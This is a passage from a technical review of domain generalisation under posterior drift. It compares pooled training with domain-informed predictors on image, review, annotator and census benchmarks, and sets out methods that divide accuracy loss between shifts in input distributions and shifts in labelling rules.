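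These 20 wins are not independent evidence, because the settings share donors. The ten test donors were the same throughout, according to a 2017 preprint by Blanchard and colleagues that reports the same error figures. In 2013, Muandet and colleagues compared the same two kinds of predictor on a different cytometry dataset, with 1,000 to 10,000 cells from each of 30 patients. The two were about equally accurate in one comparison, and the distribution-dependent predictor was better in another.

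### More domains or more points per domain

The kernel bound limits the gap between training error and risk, so we can compare it only loosely with test errors. Its terms scale as 1/√N, where N is the number of domains, and 1/√n, where n is the number of points in each domain.

Increasing the number of ellipses from 16 to 256 divides 1/√N by four. The error fell by a factor of 19 with 256 points per ellipse, much more than the bound did, but by only 12% with eight points per ellipse. Additional domains helped little until each had enough points to show its ellipse's orientation.

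In the Parkinson's problem, increasing the number of patients from 10 to 35 lowers 1/√N by 47%, and the error fell by 41% with 100 recordings per patient. In the settings shown in the table, 1/√N halved for both satellites and flow cytometry, while the errors fell by 24% and 5% respectively. In flow cytometry, the average error hardly changed between 5 and 15 training donors, and almost all of the improvement came between 15 and 20. A slow decline is consistent with the theory, because only the excess over the lowest possible error has to shrink, and that lowest error is unknown for these three problems.

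In flow cytometry, the number of points per domain (cells per donor) made almost no difference to the error. With 20 training donors, the error was 8.70% for 1,024 cells per donor and 8.63% for 16,384. The theory predicts this, since the term for cells per donor, 1/√1,024, is 0.03, while the term for the number of donors, 1/√20, is 0.22.

The other experiments give less support to the suggestion that about N points per domain are enough when far more are available. With 16 ellipses, reducing the number of points per ellipse from 256 to 16 raised the error from 23.8% to 31.6%. With 35 Parkinson's patients, reducing the number of recordings per patient from 100 to 34 raised the error from 7.5 to 10.5 points, which removed most of the advantage over pooling.

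### Separating posterior drift from a richer function class

When using P(X) lowers the error on new domains, the input distributions must contain usable information about the labels. The best label for an input may still be the same in every domain, because, as Zhu and colleagues showed, domain information can also help a predictor that is too simple to represent one rule that is correct everywhere.

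This second explanation is a serious possibility in flow cytometry, where Blanchard and colleagues used linear kernels on the inputs. The pooled predictor was a single linear classifier for all donors, and the kernel predictor was a linear classifier whose weights varied with the average of each donor's cells. A single curved boundary for all donors might have done as well as either.

In the other two problems, both predictors used Gaussian kernels, which are universal. But the Parkinson's predictors had at most 3,500 training recordings, and a model fitted to so few examples has to be fairly smooth. The pooled Parkinson's error did not improve with five times as many recordings per patient, which is the best sign of posterior drift in the three problems. The error would stop improving if pooling had already reached the Bayes risk for fixed predictors, but too few patients or too much smoothing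 could also explain it.

A better comparison would vary the capacity of the predictor, from a linear classifier up to a large neural network, and train three versions at each level:

- a fixed predictor;
- the same predictor with the domain's P(X) as an extra input;
- the same predictor with the P(X) of another, randomly chosen domain.

The third version is a placebo, with as many inputs and parameters as the second but an extra input that has no real connection to the domain. If the second version loses its advantage over the first as capacity grows, the original gain came from the restricted function class. If the fixed predictor's error levels off and the second version is still clearly better than both others, the best label for an input probably does depend on the domain.

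The test would have to measure all errors on held-out domains, because a flexible fixed predictor can learn where each training donor's cells lie and apply a separate rule to each. The cytometry data suit this test because they have tens of thousands of cells per donor, but with only 30 donors it would be important to report the difference for each one. The ellipses could be used to check the procedure. The advantage of using P(X) should persist at every capacity when the long axis determines the labels, and disappear when a fixed vertical line does.

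## Experiments with neural networks and benchmark data

The kernel experiments compared a predictor that used P(X) with one that did not. Since then, researchers have mostly compared training methods to see which finds the best fixed predictor. They usually take a neural network already trained on a large general dataset, fine-tune it on several labelled domains, and test it on a domain they left out. The main finding is that well-tuned pooled training is hard to outperform.

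### Pooled training as a baseline

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) built a common test called DomainBed because earlier papers had used different networks, data and tuning rules. The first version has seven image datasets and nine training methods, including pooled training, invariant risk minimisation, worst-case training and several ways of aligning features. For each dataset, they left out one domain at a time for testing and trained on the others. Every method had the same network, the same random changes to the training images and 20 random settings of its tuning parameters. They repeated the whole study three times and trained 45,900 networks in all.

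Choosing among the 20 settings is difficult because domain generalisation provides no labels from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three selection rules. The table shows accuracy averaged over the seven datasets.

| How to choose the settings | Pooled training | Best other method | Worst other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on spare images from the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% | 65.5% |
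| Accuracy on a training domain left out in turn | 63.8% | 64.7% | 61.1% |
| Accuracy on labelled images from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.4% | 68.2% |

No method beat pooled training by more than one percentage point under any of the rules. Pooled training also beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. They suspect that the larger network, altered images and careful tuning explain this, and note that the same changes might help rival methods.

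The coloured digits, where the relation between colour and label changes, are an exception. Under the first selection rule, every method scored between 51.5% and 52.0% on them. When settings were chosen using labels from the test domain, invariant risk minimisation reached 70.2% and pooled training 58.5%. These better settings were also available under the first rule, but testing on held-out images from the training domains could not reveal them, because colour predicts the label well in those images. The coloured digits also account for about four-fifths of the drop in pooled accuracy between the first and second rows.

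Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, found that the pooled baseline in DomainBed was itself poorly tuned. They kept its objective and changed the rest of the training procedure:

- They trained until accuracy on spare source images stopped improving, then retrained on all the source images, including the spare ones.
- They started from better pretrained weights.
- They kept the network close to its starting point, by training the new final layer first and by averaging the weights over the course of training.

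The last change addresses the risk that fine-tuning will erase useful features when the pretraining data resemble the test domain more than the source domains do. For example, a network might be pretrained on photographs, fine-tuned on sketches and then tested on photographs.

On five of the DomainBed datasets, these changes raised the average accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, from 64.2% to 68.9%. Aligning the means and covariances of the features had added 0.3 points to the old baseline, and adversarial alignment had lowered it by 1.6. The best earlier combination of methods had reached 68.1%. With a vision transformer, a newer type of network, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 78.6%. Some of that gain may come from the starting weights, which Teterwak and colleagues took from DINOv2, a family of image networks trained without labels.

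*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark built from shifts that occur in real applications. One of its datasets consists of Amazon product reviews, with each reviewer as a domain and the star rating as the label. Zhu and colleagues quote the public leaderboard, where pooled training has an accuracy of 72.0% on this dataset. Worst-case training, feature alignment, invariant risk minimisation and a method that mixes training examples score between 70.0% and 71.1%.

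### Why a fixed predictor is often enough for images

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that in all their datasets except the coloured digits, the domain changes the distribution of images but is probably uninformative about how images map to labels. If so, these datasets have what Zhu and colleagues call a universal Bayes classifier, and domain metadata cannot lower the best possible error.

The results of Teterwak and colleagues support this explanation. Terra Incognita, one of the five datasets, contains pictures of wild animals from cameras at different locations. The vision transformer's accuracy on it rose from 35.3% to 67.4%, although the network received no information about the location. At least 32 points of the original error therefore came from weak features and poor training rather than conflicting labelling rules.

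Networks do not need domain information because one rule works well across the domains. Invariance methods find that rule no more reliably than pooled training does, possibly because large pretrained networks already have features that work across styles, which leaves these methods little to add.

On the Amazon reviews, pooled training probably leads for a different reason. Reviewers differ in how they turn opinions into stars, but all the methods quoted from the leaderboard are fixed predictors, so the same minimum error applies to all of them. Comparing them cannot show whether a second argument would help. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz saw promise in algorithms that adapt at test time.

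### How a network can take a domain as input

An ordinary network takes a fixed-length list of numbers as input, but a sample from a domain can have any size. Researchers have dealt with this in several ways.

**Averaged embeddings.** Domain2Vec, which Deshmukh, Bansal and Rastogi proposed in 2018, condenses the sample into one vector. In the version that Zhu and colleagues implemented, the vector is

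v = ρ( (1/n) Σ_i φ(x_i) ),

where φ and ρ are small neural networks. The classifier receives v together with the input x. Because v depends on an average, the order of the sample does not matter and its size can vary. The method is a neural counterpart of the kernel embedding, but it learns φ from the data. In the two-domain example, φ(x) = x is enough, because v can then be the sample mean. For the rotated ellipses, φ would have to include the product of the two coordinates, so that the average reveals which way the ellipse leans.

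**Domain prototypes.** In 2021, Dubey and colleagues split the task into two stages. They first train φ to tell the domains apart, so that inputs from one domain lie near that domain's average, its prototype. They then train a classifier that receives the input and the prototype. In the first stage, φ may learn a difference, such as brightness, that separates two domains perfectly but is irrelevant to the labels, and miss a subtler difference that affects them.

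**Adaptive risk minimisation** (Zhang and colleagues, 2021) makes each training step imitate a test. The algorithm draws a batch of examples from one training domain and adapts the network using only the inputs. It then measures the adapted network's loss on the labels and changes the original weights to reduce that loss, so that the network learns to adapt well.

Batch normalisation is a simple form of adaptation that subtracts a feature's mean over the batch and divides by its standard deviation. Applying it to x in the two-domain example produces the error-free rule, apart from sampling error. In the covariate-shift version, it removes the position of x relative to zero, which raises the lowest possible error from zero to 34.1%.

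**Reweighted heads.** D3G, a method that Yao and colleagues published in 2024, has a separate final layer, or head, for each training domain. It compares the new domain's metadata with those of the training domains and averages the heads' predictions:

f(x, m) = Σ_i w_i(m) · f_i(x).

The weights w_i are larger for more similar domains, much as in the kernel predictor's weighted vote. Zhu and colleagues point out that this design can perform poorly when there are many domains with few labels each, because each head belongs to a single domain.

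*Context is Environment*, by Gupta and colleagues, uses a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The network reads unlabelled inputs from one domain in sequence and predicts each label from the current input and the earlier ones. The first prediction has no context, so the network begins as a fixed predictor and can improve as more inputs arrive. It can therefore start predicting before a sample has been collected. It also doesn't have to compress the earlier inputs into one vector, although it can read only a limited number of them.

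Using unlabelled context differs from the usual way of prompting a language model with solved examples, because solved examples from the new domain contain target labels, which domain generalisation rules out. With unlabelled context, the lowest possible error is still R_meta, however capable the network is.

Zhu and colleagues tested a simple form of domain-informed training on image, review and annotator data. For the two text tasks, they added the metadata to the network's input as ordinary text. They wanted to check their theory, so the most useful comparison is with their own pooled predictors.

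### Image styles

PACS was the test where Zhu and colleagues expected little benefit from adding a description of the image's style. They extracted image features with pretrained networks, keeping the weights fixed, and used a small language model to turn a short description of the style, such as "a pencil sketch", into a vector. They then trained a linear classifier on three styles and tested it on the fourth, using either the image features alone or the features together with the vector.

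The table shows accuracy without and with the description, averaged over the four test styles. CLIP is a family of networks trained on captioned images, and DINOv3 is the successor to DINOv2. The first two CLIP networks differ mainly in how finely they divide the image.

| Image network | Smallest or coarsest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.0% → 95.4% | 96.7% → 96.8% | 98.6% → 98.6% |
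| DINOv2 | 87.6% → 89.0% | 93.8% → 94.1% | 96.1% → 96.3% |
| DINOv3 | 91.7% → 93.3% | 91.3% → 94.0% | 95.4% → 96.2% |

The gain is smallest for the largest network in each family, as the theory predicts when one rule is correct everywhere. But the gain does not always fall as network size increases, since the middle DINOv3 network gained more than the smallest one. Almost all of the middle network's gain came from photographs, where accuracy rose from 79.6% to 90.8%. Photographs also account for about three-quarters of the gain of the smallest DINOv2 network.

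The classifier is linear, so it adds a score from the image to a score from the description, which is the same for every image in a style. The description can therefore make "person" more likely for all photographs, but it cannot change which visual features indicate a person. The gains may reflect different proportions of the seven classes in each style. The description may also account for differences between styles during training, which would leave better weights on the image features. In either case, the experiment could not have detected a labelling rule that depends on style in a more complicated way.

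The classifier also has very little from which to learn the effect of a description, because it is trained on only three descriptions and must extrapolate to a fourth.

### Reviews by unseen reviewers

The Amazon experiment is a much better test of domain generalisation under posterior drift. The training set has 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people, and the test set has 100,050 reviews by 1,334 other people. As metadata, Zhu and colleagues used 20 randomly chosen reviews by the same person, placed after the review to be rated and without their star ratings. They fine-tuned a language model that can read long texts, and ran each method three times.

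| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 72.2 ± 1.1% | 55.1 ± 0.8% |
| D3G | 71.8 ± 0.1% | 54.7 ± 0.0% |
| With 20 other reviews | 73.4 ± 0.1% | 56.4 ± 0.8% |

The average rose by 1.2 points, about as much as pooled training varied between runs. With only three runs, this comparison is weak evidence. Zhu and colleagues also trained simpler classifiers on top of language models with fixed weights. Averaging the representations of a reviewer's texts and adding the result to the input improved accuracy in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.1 points, so a small real gain is likely. A learned Domain2Vec average did about as well as the plain one.

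The gain is small compared with the effects of other choices. In these simpler classifiers, replacing one pretrained language model with another raised pooled accuracy by about five points.

The second column of the table gives accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers, which measures how well a predictor does on reviewers whose ratings it predicts poorly. Test reviewers have 75 reviews each on average. If every reviewer had exactly 75, an improvement of 1.3 percentage points at the 10th percentile would be one more correct rating out of 75.

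Accuracy still varies widely between reviewers. If true accuracy were 72% for every reviewer, chance alone would put the 10th percentile at about 66%. Under pooled training the 10th percentile is 55%, so true accuracy is much lower for some reviewers than for others. Unusual rating habits or texts that are harder to interpret could explain this. The 20 extra reviews close little of the gap between reviewers.

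There are several possible reasons for the small gain:

- A person's writing may reveal little about how generously they award stars. In that case R_meta is close to R_input, and a better network would not help.
- The model may have read too little. Zhu and colleagues limited the input to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), or about 98 for each of the 21 reviews if they were equally long.
- With 1,252 training reviewers, the model may have had too few examples of how writing and rating habits go together.

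Varying the number of training reviewers and the number of reviews in the context would help distinguish these explanations. Twenty reviews by a different person could serve as a control.

### Annotators and the 90.5% result

The third experiment gave a far larger gain. Díaz, Johnson and colleagues (*Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, 2018) studied whether software that detects positive and negative opinions treats the words "old" and "young" differently. The related dataset contains short texts rated on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. According to Biester, Sharma and colleagues (*Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, 2022), the training texts are tweets containing "old" or "young", and the test texts come from blog posts about ageing.

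Each annotator is a domain, and the metadata are the annotator's 12-field profile: age, race, Hispanic or Latino origin, where the person grew up, where they live now, region, income, education, employment, living situation, politics and gender. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model by current standards, with and without the profile in its input.

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
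| Invariant risk minimisation | 48.1% |
| Feature alignment | 48.4% |
| Worst-case training | 49.1% |
| Pooled training | 49.1% |
| D3G, with profiles | 54.2% |
| Domain-informed training, with profiles | 90.5% |

The 59,235 training sentences the paper describes must be individual ratings, because Biester and colleagues count 14,071 texts with 4.21 ratings each, which gives almost exactly that number. The test set has 1,419 ratings, probably of the 338 sentences on which Díaz and colleagues had tested their own classifiers. These were 169 blog sentences containing "old" and copies with "young" in its place, and at 4.2 ratings each they would have about 1,420 ratings. A test on 169 near-identical pairs is narrow, but its narrowness cannot explain a gain of 41 points.

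#### The annotators really do disagree

*You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that only about 6% of the texts in these data have a unanimous rating, while 47% have two different ratings and 40% have three. If each text had four ratings, a fixed predictor, which gives one answer per text, could match at most about 64% of the ratings, even if it had seen them all.

Deng and colleagues trained six language models of different types and sizes on the text alone. All six had an accuracy between 45.8% and 48.8%, so more capacity did not help these fixed predictors. When the largest model was also given information about who the annotator was, its accuracy rose from 48.8% to 69.8%. One would expect this pattern under posterior drift.

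#### The test annotators also appear in training

Deng and colleagues tested their model on annotators whose ratings it had been trained on. They used the dataset's original training and test sets, and state that the same annotators appear in both. They count 1,481 annotators in total, the same number that Zhu and colleagues report for the training set alone, so all 878 test annotators must also have rated training texts. The average annotator rated 40 training texts.

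The 90.5% result therefore applies only to new sentences labelled by known annotators. Zhu and colleagues' framework estimates the risk by holding out entire domains, as their Amazon experiment does, but here the training and test domains overlap.

The overlap matters because people have strong rating habits. Deng and colleagues tried a rule that always predicts the annotator's most frequent rating in the training data, regardless of the text. It was right 49.5% of the time, slightly more often than the pooled model that uses the text.

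A model can use such habits only if it can identify the annotator, and a profile with 12 fields makes this easy. If each field had only two equally common values and the fields were independent, there would be 4,096 possible profiles, and about 70% of the 1,481 annotators would have a unique one. With three values per field, the figure would be 99.7%. Real profiles are less distinctive because fields are correlated and some answers are much more common than others, but several of these fields have more than three possible answers. The profile is therefore probably enough to identify most annotators, or nearly so.

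#### What helps with a stranger

Deng and colleagues tested their method on both known and new annotators. The method learns a vector for each annotator, a vector that summarises the annotator's past labels, or both, and adds these to the representation of the text. The table shows BERT's accuracy on five datasets, using the best of the three variants for each.

| Task | Known annotators: text only | Known annotators: best variant | New annotators: text only | New annotators: best variant |
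|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment about age | 47.1% | 64.6% | 43.9% | 40.8% |
| Emotion | 63.0% | 70.0% | 62.9% | 62.0% |
| Humour | 54.3% | 58.2% | 54.3% | 53.5% |
| Offensive language | 75.1% | 76.7% | 74.9% | 74.2% |
| Whether a text implies a statement | 40.8% | 44.4% | 40.8% | 40.8% |

The extra information helped on all five tasks when the annotators were known, but for new annotators it helped on none and lowered accuracy by three points on the sentiment data. This is expected, because the model has no past labels from a new annotator. The results show how much a test on known annotators can overstate performance on new ones.

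A profile describes a new person, so it could succeed where these vectors fail. The evidence that demographic facts predict ratings is mixed. When Deng and colleagues grouped the annotators in the sentiment data by rating pattern, the groups differed in their most common demographic features. Biester and colleagues found that men in the same data used the intermediate ratings more often than women, but neither sex agreed significantly more with the overall ratings or with its own members.

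*Beyond Demographics* (2025) tests this more directly with larger language models. Fine-tuning with annotators' gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve predictions of their individual ratings, but fine-tuning with the individuals' own annotations helped by a relatively large margin. Four fields identify a person much less precisely than 12 do, so this result fits the idea that the longer profile helps mainly as an identifier. The other eight fields, such as politics, might still contain useful information.

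#### Evidence from simpler classifiers

Zhu and colleagues repeated the annotator experiment with language models whose weights they kept fixed. They represented the sentence and the profile as two vectors and trained either a linear classifier or a small neural network on the pair. They used two models to represent the sentence.

| Classifier | Sentence model | Sentence only | Sentence and profile |
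|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | First | 45.9% | 46.4% |
| Linear | Second | 43.1% | 43.9% |
| Small neural network | First | 55.1% | 78.5% |
| Small neural network | Second | 53.9% | 83.4% |

The small network reached 55.1% without the profile, six points more than the fine-tuned pooled model. The model that reached 90.5% beats this stronger baseline by 35 points and the pooled model by 41.

In a linear classifier, the profile can only shift each rating's score by an amount that is the same for every sentence. This can capture a general tendency, such as older people giving more positive ratings. The gain was less than one point, so general tendencies that are linear in the profile vector explain almost nothing.

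The small network may have gained 23 to 30 points by learning an interaction between profile and sentence, such as a particular group's reaction to jokes about retirement. Or it may have learned to recognise individual profiles and the rating habits that go with them. A linear classifier cannot learn such interactions, and it can learn individual habits only to a limited extent, because it cannot give nearly 1,500 people separate habits through a single profile vector of ordinary size. The results are therefore consistent with both explanations.

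Recognition is the simpler explanation, because some annotators appear in both the training and test data. An interaction that held for whole groups would probably also produce some general tendencies, which the linear classifier should have found.

#### Recognition does not explain everything

Recognising the annotators still does not fully explain the 90.5% result. A known annotator's identity already determines everything in their profile, yet BERT reached only 64.6% when Deng and colleagues gave it the identity directly.

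Differences in method could explain part of this. Zhu and colleagues trained for ten passes through the data, while Deng and colleagues trained for three at one-fifth the learning rate. Putting a profile in the input also lets BERT relate every word of the sentence to every field, while Deng and colleagues add their vectors at a single position. But when Deng and colleagues put an annotator's ID number into the text, accuracy fell to 39.2%.

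The result also implies that annotators are remarkably consistent. A model can predict nine out of ten ratings on a five-point scale only if mood, carelessness and hesitation between neighbouring ratings add very little noise to the annotators' ratings of new sentences. An undetected leak of test labels into the input or the training data would also explain the result. Nothing in the paper shows such a leak, but a figure so far above the identity-based result needs independent replication.

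A better experiment would hold out all the ratings of some annotators, train on the rest, and test the model on the held-out annotators with three inputs: the sentence alone, the sentence with the annotator's own profile, and the sentence with someone else's profile. It should exclude any held-out annotator whose profile matches one in the training data. If the model mainly identifies individuals from their profiles, the correct profile should give little advantage, and accuracy should be close to the 44% that Deng and colleagues found for new annotators with text alone. If the model has learned how people with different backgrounds read the same sentence, accuracy should be clearly higher with the correct profile than with either of the other inputs.

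## Measurements of how labelling rules change in real data

Annotators and reviewers are an obvious place to look for posterior drift. In most other data, P(X) and P(Y|X) change together, so a fall in accuracy could be due to either or both. To find out how common posterior drift is, we need to divide the lost accuracy between the two changes.

### Dividing the loss between P(X) and P(Y|X)

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) compares a model's errors in two domains on the same inputs. The method takes a model f from a source domain and needs only enough labelled target examples to measure f's error in the target. As in the section on classical bounds, e_S(x) and e_T(x) are the probabilities that f is wrong about an input x in the source and in the target. If e_S(x) and e_T(x) differ, the labelling rule must have changed, because the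 model and the input are the same.

To get a single number, Cai and colleagues average over a common input distribution C, which gives most weight to inputs that occur often in both domains. Its density is proportional to

p_S(x) · p_T(x) / ( p_S(x) + p_T(x) ).

The change in error, R_T(f) − R_S(f), is then the sum of three terms:

1. E_C[e_S] − E_S[e_S] is the effect of moving from source inputs to common inputs under the source's labelling rule.
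2. E_C[e_T] − E_C[e_S] is the effect of switching to the target's labelling rule on the common inputs.
3. E_T[e_T] − E_C[e_T] is the effect of moving from common inputs to target inputs under the target's labelling rule.

Term 2 is the loss from P(Y|X). Terms 1 and 3 together are the loss from P(X).

In this example with invented numbers, a model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within a month. Its only input is the patient's age group, and it always predicts "no return".

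| Age group | Share of source | Share of target | Share of common distribution | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 60% | 30% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 40 to 70 | 40% | 40% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Over 70 | 0% | 30% | 0% | unknown | 40% |

The model's average error rises by 16 points, from 14% in the source to 30% in the target. On the common distribution, the error is 15% under the source's rule and 25% under the target's. The three terms are therefore 1, 10 and 5 points, and the change in P(Y|X) accounts for 10 of the 16, or 62.5%.

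The source has no patients over 70, so nobody can measure how often the model would have been wrong about them under the source's rule. They have no weight in the common distribution, and their errors count entirely as loss from P(X). Suppose the target hospital discharges elderly patients too early, so that 70% of them return instead of 40%. The total loss rises to 25 points and the share attributed to P(Y|X) falls to 40%, although the extra loss comes from how the target hospital treats its patients. If the two domains had no inputs in common, the split would be undefined.

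With many features, most combinations of values are too rare for a table like this. Cai and colleagues instead train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. They weight each example by the probability that it came from the other domain, after correcting for unequal sample sizes. The weighted averages of the errors on source and target examples estimate E_C[e_S] and E_C[e_T], respectively. Because these weights are probabilities, they cannot grow without limit as ordinary importance weights can.

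Cai and colleagues tested the method on employment data with a shift they had created. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under had an accuracy of 66% in the general population. The decomposition correctly attributed the drop in accuracy to the change in P(X), mainly to inputs that were rare in training, and training on more people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. When the training data included older people but over-represented young ones, reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

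The terms can also be negative. In the two-domain example, the threshold at −1 has an error rate of 0% in the source and 47.7% in the target. About 81% of the common distribution lies in the disputed strip between −1 and +1, so the loss from P(Y|X) is 81 percentage points and the loss from P(X) is −33 points. One term's "share" of the loss can therefore exceed 100%. In the covariate-shift version, the loss from P(Y|X) is zero for every predictor, as it should be.

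Performance can drop because P(Y|X) has changed even when the best label for each X has not. In the hospital example, "no return" is still the best prediction for every age group in the target, so no other classifier that sees only age could do better. The outcomes have become harder to predict. By the narrower definition of Zhu and colleagues, this is not posterior drift. To detect a change in the best label, we have to compare the source-trained model with the best model for the target.

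### Census and traffic records

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied the decomposition to five tabular datasets, three from the US census and two from traffic records. The domains are mostly states or cities. They tested 22 training methods with 200 settings each per pair of domains, for a total of more than 86,000 model configurations. To divide the losses, they used XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees. The table shows seven pairs that they selected to represent different kinds of shift.

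| What the model predicts | Source → target | Accuracy lost | Share from P(Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of $50,000 or more | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Change of address | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% |
| Severe road accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% |
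| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |
| Income of $50,000 or more | Mostly younger → mostly older Californians | 11.2 points | 0% |

Liu and colleagues had to construct the last pair artificially because changes in P(Y|X) dominated almost all the natural shifts, except those over time.

Among pairs that lost more than 8 points, they report that P(Y|X) accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2% and for over 60% of it in 70.2%. In their introduction, they write that P(Y|X) was the main cause in 80% of pairs. They count 169 pairs with losses above 8 points, but 169 is also the total number of natural pairs in the selected settings, whatever the loss. No whole number of pairs out of 169 gives 87.2% or 70.2%, but 41 out of 47 gives the first and 33 out of 47 gives the second. The percentages were therefore probably calculated from fewer than 169 pairs.

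The pairs are not independent either, because 150 of the 169 come from three census tasks with one source state each. The result is good evidence that changes in P(Y|X) matter for predictions about Americans in different states, but weaker evidence about tabular data in general.

Two larger studies support this finding. Liu and colleagues expanded their work in a 2025 revision, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, which covers eight datasets, 172 pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 model configurations, and again found that shifts in P(Y|X) were the most prevalent. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, studied all 7,650 ordered pairs of 51 US states and territories on three census tasks and found a similar result. The two projects share data and some researchers, so their findings are not fully independent.

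By contrast, Liu and colleagues found that the labelling rule largely carried over between domains in five older tabular benchmarks, where the domains are groups defined by sex and race. They trained a model on the largest group, and its error on the smallest group was close to that of the best model for that group. The way researchers define the domains can therefore determine whether a benchmark contains posterior drift.

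### How robust methods performed

None of the methods designed for distribution shift consistently outperformed ordinary training. In the 2023 study, tree ensembles were competitive on the target in six of the seven selected pairs, but they lost about as much accuracy between source and target as other methods. Their advantage probably came from fitting the source better. Methods for imbalanced data and for fairness performed much like the XGBoost models they were built on.

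Distributionally robust methods, which train for the worst distribution within some distance of the training data, did well on some pairs and badly on others. Namkoong's *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* reports a later analysis of 10,000 such models. The type of model mattered more than the set of distributions it was trained to handle, and the worst-case distributions did not resemble the real target states. Training for the worst case can therefore worsen performance without preparing a model for the shift that occurs.

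Posterior drift also makes it harder to choose between models. On image benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the source are usually more accurate in the target. Liu and colleagues found this pattern for the artificial age shift and the change over time, where a straight line explained 84% and 75% of the variation in target accuracy, respectively. For the other five pairs, it explained between 4% and 51%. In the California to Puerto Rico case, using labelled target data to choose settings substantially improved both tree ensembles and robust methods.

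*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* covers 15 tasks in areas such as finance, education and healthcare. It finds a linear trend between source and target accuracy, which makes it doubtful that the weak correlations Liu and colleagues found are typical of tabular data. It also links larger drops in accuracy to larger changes in label proportions. This second result conflicts less with their finding about labelling rules, since a change in label proportions usually changes P(Y|X) too.

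Causal methods have not solved the problem in practice. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) reports that using causal techniques to improve generalisation was infeasible on all of the many tabular datasets it studied. This suggests that such data rarely meet the assumptions of the theory behind invariant prediction, but does not contradict the theory itself. Results on medical data are similar. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) cites one study in which several leading methods failed to improve predictions of death across hospitals in eICU, an intensive-care database, and another in which they failed across years in the MIMIC database.

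### Why the labelling rule changes

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables are the main reason tabular data differ from images. A photograph usually contains everything needed to label it, but a census record omits much that affects a person's income. If an omitted variable affects the label and is distributed differently in two domains, P(Y|X) differs between them even when the underlying process is the same.

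The next table, again with invented numbers, shows how this works for a group of people in two states. They all have the same age, sex and family situation, so a model without education data makes the same prediction for each of them.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Employed, among people with a degree | 80% | 80% |
| Employed, among people without a degree | 40% | 40% |
| Share of people with a degree | 20% | 60% |
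| Employed, among everyone in the group | 48% | 64% |

If the data omit education, the best prediction is "not employed" in state A and "employed" in state B. A model trained in A is correct for 52% of people in A and 36% in B. Training on both states, with state as an input, raises accuracy in B to 64%. If the data include education, the best rule in both states is to predict "employed" for people with a degree and "not employed" for the rest. This rule is correct for 64% of people in A and 72% in B. Measuring education improves accuracy more than knowing the state here, because education also distinguishes people within each state.

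Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia without information about education, then applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. Using the decomposition, they attributed much of the loss to a change in P(Y|X). When they trained a new model in West Virginia with education included, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%.

The California to Puerto Rico case is closer to what an analyst would face, because nobody had removed a variable on purpose. Liu and colleagues fitted one model to each domain's labels on the inputs common to both, then used a small decision tree to find where the models disagreed most. The disagreement was largest for college-educated people in jobs such as management, business and education. Liu and colleagues guessed that language was the reason, since Puerto Rico is mostly Spanish-speaking, and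 added census data on English proficiency. This raised accuracy in Puerto Rico from 71.4% to 79.7% and reduced the drop in accuracy from California to Puerto Rico from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1.

The same variable brought no significant improvement in South Dakota, where the California model lost 9.9 points, 65% of it because P(Y|X) changed. A variable that restores a common rule for one pair of domains may therefore not help with another. Liu and colleagues also tried collecting extra labels instead of adding a variable, and found that 250 labels from the part of the Puerto Rican population where the rules differed most were more useful than 250 chosen at random.

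Labelling rules also change because treatment and measurement differ between domains. For cancer and other patient cohorts, *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) points to unrecorded factors, such as genomic alterations, and to differences in standards of care between centres. Two patients with identical records may have different chances of survival because one centre offers a better treatment. Measurement error can have the same effect, as with the two laboratory instruments in the first section. When people supply the labels, their standards are part of the rule, as with the annotators discussed earlier.

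### Tests that separate the two shifts

If a change in P(X) explains a loss in performance, reweighting the source data should recover most of it. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) tests this on real data where performance dropped. Reweighting for covariate or label shift recovered at most 15% of the drop and sometimes made the model worse, while letting the model change how it uses just six features recovered all of it. The paper concludes that covariate or label shift alone cannot explain the drop. It also says that the sample was probably too small for reweighting to work well, so the success of the six-feature update is stronger evidence than the failure of reweighting. The paper also identifies 87 pairs of states in census income data where a model trained on the source state underperforms in the target state.

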